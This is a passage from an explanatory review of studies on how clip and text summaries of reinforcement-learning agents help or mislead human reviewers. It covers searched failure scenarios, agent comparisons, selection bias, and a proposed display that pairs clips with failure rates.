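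| Clips | Picked the true continuation | Predicted success or failure correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% (10 people) | 63% (19 people) |
| Critical states | 15% (10 people) | 64% (17 people) |
| Explored | 36% (10 people) | 69% (21 people) |

In the first task, people who had watched ordinary clips scored far below the 33% expected from guessing. The agent usually failed from the new room, but one of the two false videos showed an agent that always succeeded, and people who had just watched ten competent runs probably chose that one. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed that an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere.

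Explored clips beat both alternatives by a statistically significant margin, but 36% is barely better than guessing. These participants had seen the agent in the room they were asked about. If they had learned only that it fails there, they could have ruled out the successful video and guessed between the other two, for an expected score of 50%. So the explored clips seem to have prevented a false belief about the agent without teaching people much about how it behaves.

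In the second task, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Each of the two policies could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "it will fail" would have scored 75%, more than any group did.

Ten people per group is a very small sample, and the participants had little reason to study the clips carefully. The world was also simple enough for Frost and colleagues to write by hand an exploring policy that could walk to any open square. The study therefore tests whether varied starting places help people, but not whether a learned explorer could find such places in a building or on a road. In a related article, *Explaining robot policies*, Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) recommend critical states when there are many possible situations to understand, and explored states when the agent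 will be used in different conditions from those it trained in.

### Choosing between two agents

People do much better when they only have to pick the better of two agents. HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent separately, so it is not ideal for this comparison. Two decent agents may rate the same moments as important and act the same way in them, so their summaries look alike even if the agents behave differently elsewhere.

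In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) look for disagreements between two agents instead. Their program runs one agent and checks at every step what the other would do. When the two choose different actions, the program lets the second agent act for a few steps, records what both do, and then returns the second agent to the point where they disagreed. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed.

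The program ranks disagreements by how much the two final states differ in value. It puts both agents' value estimates on a scale from 0 to 1, adds them together for each final state, and takes the difference between the two sums. If both agents rate one final state at 0.9 and the other at 0.3, the disagreement scores 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, but they end up in the same place, the score is zero.

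Amitai and Amir had 74 people compare agents that played Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points, about twice as many as either of the others. In all three pairings, people who saw where the two agents disagreed identified the better one significantly more often than people who saw a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. Many in the HIGHLIGHTS group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs.

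A second experiment, with 45 people and simulated highway driving, had mixed results. Both kinds of clips misled people, because five clips are few enough for coincidences to matter. One HIGHLIGHTS summary showed a car trained to keep its distance from others, but the car happened to be in the bottom lane in every clip. One set of disagreements showed a cautious car driving fast because its lane was empty, which made it look inconsiderate.

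These disagreements start from states that one of the agents reached in an ordinary run. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, instead change the environment to make two agents behave differently. They run two copies of a simulator in parallel, each with one robot crossing a crowd of ten people. A search program controls the crowd and makes the same choices in both copies, so any difference comes from the robots.

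At every step, the program earns a reward for the difference between the robots' actions:

d_a = the sum of (a₁ᵢ − a₂ᵢ)²,

where a₁ᵢ and a₂ᵢ are the two robots' values for each part i of the action, such as speed to the right. When either robot reaches its goal, the program also earns α × d_s, where d_s is the same sum calculated from the robots' final states and α sets how much it counts.

The final term is necessary because robots can act differently without ending up in different places. Suppose one robot moves right at 1 meter per second while the other moves left at the same speed, and they swap directions at every step. Each step adds (1 − (−1))² = 4 to the total, but both robots only jitter in place. If they finish 6 meters apart, d_s is at least 36, and a viewer can see the difference. Tree search, the method that found near-collisions between aircraft, looks for the crowd movements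 with the highest total.

Du and colleagues compared three versions of one robot, taken from different points in its training. Their baseline, N-first, moved the crowd at random and kept the first runs it produced. Forty people watched the versions in pairs, picked the better one each time, and later ranked all three.

| Task | Searched clips | N-first clips | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the better of two robots | 95% (114 of 120 answers) | 54% (65 of 120) | 50% |
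| Rank all three correctly | 65% (26 of 40 rankings) | 30% (12 of 40) | 17% |

This effect is large, and showing the robots in the same situation can't explain it, because the N-first clips did that too. But in Amitai and Amir's study, the HIGHLIGHTS group watched two separate videos, so part of the benefit could have come from the side-by-side display.

The search helped people most when they compared the two best robots. About 80% of people who saw searched clips agreed that it was easy to tell their top two apart, compared with 35% of those who saw N-first clips. Two good robots both handle most crowds well, so random clips rarely show a crowd that only one of them can handle.

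People probably find comparison easier than prediction because they need to know much less. To predict what the delivery robot will do in the lobby, a reviewer has to generalize from other rooms, but to say which of two robots did better, the reviewer only has to watch both of them in the lobby. Misunderstanding the task also matters less in a comparison. Someone who thinks crossing a crowd is easier than it is will judge both robots too harshly but may still rank them correctly.

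But a misleading clip can lead people to the wrong answer. Du and colleagues' search rewards any large difference, whichever robot does better. Suppose robot A gets stuck in 1% of crowds and robot B in 5%. The most dramatic difference might come from one of the crowds that stops only A, and nearly everyone who watched it would pick B. The study used only a few clips, so one like that could have changed the results a lot. Even a correct comparison doesn't show that the better robot is good enough to use.

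### Deciding when to step in and whether to accept an update

Recent studies have tested summaries on decisions closer to those a supervisor makes. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, studied when people would take over from a simulated car. The car drove well in three lanes of a highway, but in the leftmost lane it mostly repeated one action, either speeding up or slowing down.

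Their program scored each candidate summary, a set of five recorded runs, by training a small model to imitate the car from those runs alone and then testing the model on other runs. The set scored higher when the average of −ln p was lower, where p is the probability the model gave to the car's real action. An evolutionary search looked for the set with the highest score.

The researchers showed 160 people either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set of clips, then showed them pairs of paused scenes and asked which scene they would take control in. People who had seen the high-scoring set chose significantly better and were more likely to recognize the trouble in the left lane. But the program had rated the comparison set as poor, so it's unclear how much better the high-scoring set is than five random runs.

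In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied how people decide whether an update has improved an agent. The agent collected colored balls on a grid and had to avoid lava. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and a program selected as the update whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Most groups then watched the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw the board where they had made their corrections, another saw a random board, and a third saw the board where the two versions' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and got every update automatically.

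The study included 280 people, and the researchers judged each choice by the agents' average scores on 18 boards. When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the most different board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the original board. People who saw the original board were better at judging whether the agent had improved on that board. An update can fix the mistake a user complained about but cause new ones elsewhere, and a replay of the original situation shows only the fix.

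This is good evidence for searched scenarios, because the random-board group also did significantly worse overall than the group that saw the most different board. But the program needed a way to score the agent to find that board. It could have used the same scoring method to calculate both versions' averages and show people which was better. The clips would be more valuable where people care about something the score leaves out, but then the search may not find the right board.

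The board with the biggest difference can also be unrepresentative. If an update gains one point on each of 17 boards and loses ten on the eighteenth, it is better on average, but the search will show the board where it is worse.

### Liking a summary and learning from it

People's opinions of a summary are a poor guide to what they learn from it. In Solomon and colleagues' study, satisfaction with the explanations didn't differ significantly between the three groups that saw comparisons. People who saw the original board gave the comparison higher ratings for helping them see the effect of their own feedback than people who saw the most different board, even though the original-board group was much worse at spotting harmful updates. Amitai and Amir likewise found no significant difference in confidence or satisfaction between people who saw disagreements and people who saw HIGHLIGHTS, although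 the HIGHLIGHTS group was less accurate.

SySLLM, the summary-writing system in *From Actions to Words*, shows the opposite pattern. People strongly preferred its summaries but were not clearly more accurate with them. The system turns each step of an agent's ordinary runs into text, such as a description of a locked door ahead and a key to the left. A language model then reads many runs and describes the agent's habits. If the text is too long to read at once, the model summarizes it in parts and then summarizes those summaries. The model writes several versions, and the system keeps one that is neither the most typical nor the most unusual.

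In a study of SySLLM, 192 people watched a two-minute video of an agent that had to find a key and unlock a door. They then saw a written SySLLM summary and a set of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, and 75.5% preferred the text. Next, each person received one kind of summary and had to match it to one of three short videos. People did better than chance with either kind, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two. For one agent, people with the text were significantly more confident, though not significantly more accurate.

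A text summary takes less time to read than 20 clips take to watch, and it can describe a habit that no single clip makes obvious. SySLLM's summaries mostly matched those written by experts who had watched the agents. On average, its summaries covered about 84% of the experts' points, and the experts' summaries supported about 84% of its points, counting partial matches as half. All the experts rejected SySLLM's claim that an agent frequently checked for walls.

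One participant liked that the summary explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners. But the language model that wrote the summary was given only descriptions of what the agent saw, what it did and what reward it got, so any motive in the summary is a guess.

A written summary of ordinary runs has the same gaps as the runs. A general sentence such as "the robot consistently avoids people" could make a gap harder to notice than a clip would, because the clip at least shows which room the robot was in. The same kind of language model could summarize searched runs, but it would have to be told that a program chose them, or it might describe a rare failure as typical behavior.

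*From Actions to Words* compared text with video, but even when both displays are visual, people can answer more accurately with one without strongly preferring it. In a study from *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 people answered questions about how several agents coordinated their tasks. They answered more accurately with a new type of summary than with flowcharts, but showed only a limited preference for it, perhaps because flowcharts were more familiar.

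### Eight failures in ten clips

Suppose a search returns ten clips of the delivery robot, and the robot fails in eight of them. In ordinary use, it fails once in 200 deliveries. A reviewer who took the clips as typical would expect 160 failures in 200 deliveries.

A search program picked the ten clips by looking for failures, and given enough attempts it could find eight failures for almost any robot. The clips prove that the failures are possible but give almost no evidence of how common they are. If the clips had been picked at random, eight failures would be overwhelming evidence that the robot was broken, because the chance of seeing that many with a true failure rate of 1 in 200 is less than one in a quadrillion. Treating a chosen sample as a fair one is called selection bias.

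Selection can also mislead people about which failures matter most. Suppose six of the eight failures happen on wet floors. Only 1 delivery in 1,000 crosses a wet floor, and the robot slips on half of those, or 1 delivery in 2,000. Wet floors therefore cause a tenth of the robot's failures but three-quarters of those in the clips. Eliminating these slips would lower the failure rate only from 0.5% to 0.45%.

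A pilot study by Menkes and colleagues provides some direct evidence that people interpret agents' clips this way. Participants saw a summary of a simulated car's driving and had to pick out the same car from several others. If the summary included collisions, they tended to choose scenes with collisions, regardless of how fast the car drove or how it changed lanes.

Research on other subjects gives a better idea of how strong the effect can be. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed people founders of five billion-dollar startups. One group saw only founders who had graduated from college, and another saw only founders who had dropped out. All the examples were true, and both groups had to acknowledge a warning that there were plenty of opposite examples. They then bet on whether a graduate or a dropout was more likely to found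 such a company. Despite the warning, people who had seen dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than people who had seen graduates.

A more specific warning may work better. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* reports that investment companies mostly advertise their best funds, and that both novices and financial professionals failed to allow for this unless the advertisement made the selection obvious. In one experiment with a large, well-known company, simply reminding people of the larger set of funds was enough. People also differ a lot. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants corrected fully for information they hadn't seen, while many ignored it completely.

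People do not always overreact to failures. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. People then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new task, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. Someone who expected the tool to succeed as often as in the examples, and wanted only to break even, would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one error and five, the average bid fell by 6 cents, while the break-even bid fell by 20. The comparison is rough because people had to write the tool's instructions and may have doubted their own ability.

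*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that after seeing an AI succeed or fail, people changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires. So reviewers may learn too little from fair samples of an agent's behavior and still overestimate how often it fails after watching clips that a search picked because they show failures.

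### Convincing patterns that aren't there

A set of failures can mislead people about the cause even if they know how rare the failures are. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues studied this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), using a program that detects objects in photographs. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, grouped similar photos on which the program made many mistakes. Fifteen computer science students looked at these groups and described where they thought the program did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza." The researchers then found new photos that fitted each description and checked whether the program's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

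| What the students saw | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% |
| PlaneSpot groups | 49% |
| Domino groups | 73% |

Only Domino did significantly better than randomly chosen mistakes. The students found both algorithms' groups easier to describe, but that didn't make their descriptions correct. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos in one of these groups, it was correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all the groups. All three students who saw the same group gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

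A group of similar failures can be misleading because an algorithm that looks for mistakes will leave out the successes that would refute the pattern. For example, ten clips of the delivery robot stuck beside a potted plant could convince reviewers that plants are the cause. But if the robot also passes 500 plants without trouble, the plants probably aren't to blame. Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people counterevidence, which here would mean clips of the robot passing plants safely. Their study used photographs rather than agents, but the explanation doesn't depend on that.

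### Combining the clips with a failure rate

Ordinary clips can hide failures, and searched clips can exaggerate them, so it makes sense to show both and label them clearly. For the delivery robot, a display might look like this:

| Part | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | Ten deliveries picked at random |
| Searched clips | Ten runs from the search, including eight failures |
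| How the program chose them | "We tried 20,000 scenarios to find failures. These ten clips come from the highest-scoring runs." |
| Estimated failure rate | "About 1 in 200 deliveries, and probably between 1 in 420 and 1 in 110" |

Ten failures in 2,000 random deliveries, for example, would give the estimated rate and roughly that range with 95% confidence. For much rarer failures, importance weighting can provide an estimate from fewer runs than random sampling would need.

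Each searched clip should also state how often the situation occurs and how often the agent fails in it. The wet-floor clip, for example, would state that 1 delivery in 1,000 crosses a wet floor and that the robot slipped in 5 of 10 repeat runs. The reviewer can then see that the failure is repeatable but uncommon. A matching clip of the robot crossing a wet floor safely would also help. Reviewers could look for more examples themselves with a tool like the one in *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), which lets people ask for the kinds of clips they want to see.

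Researchers have tested several of these parts separately. Ordinary clips helped people choose between Ms. Pac-Man agents, and searched clips helped in the studies by Du and colleagues and by Solomon and colleagues. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found that people need clips showing different aspects of an agent's behavior to understand its strengths and limitations, though all the clips came from the agent's own history. The evidence for labeling clips as selected comes from investment advertisements. Uesato and colleagues estimated failure rates but didn't test whether telling reviewers the rate changes what they believe after watching a dramatic crash.

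None of these studies tested the whole display. A good experiment would show some people only ordinary clips, others only searched clips, and others both, with and without the labels and the rate. Everyone would then estimate how many of the next 1,000 deliveries will fail and predict what the robot will do in situations they haven't seen. The estimates should help identify people who think the robot fails 80% of the time, and the predictions should help identify those who think it never fails. People who see the rate could copy their estimate from the screen, so a better test for them would be to decide how many people to assign to supervise the robot. Someone can repeat "1 in 200" correctly and still assign supervisors as if every delivery were likely to end in a crash.
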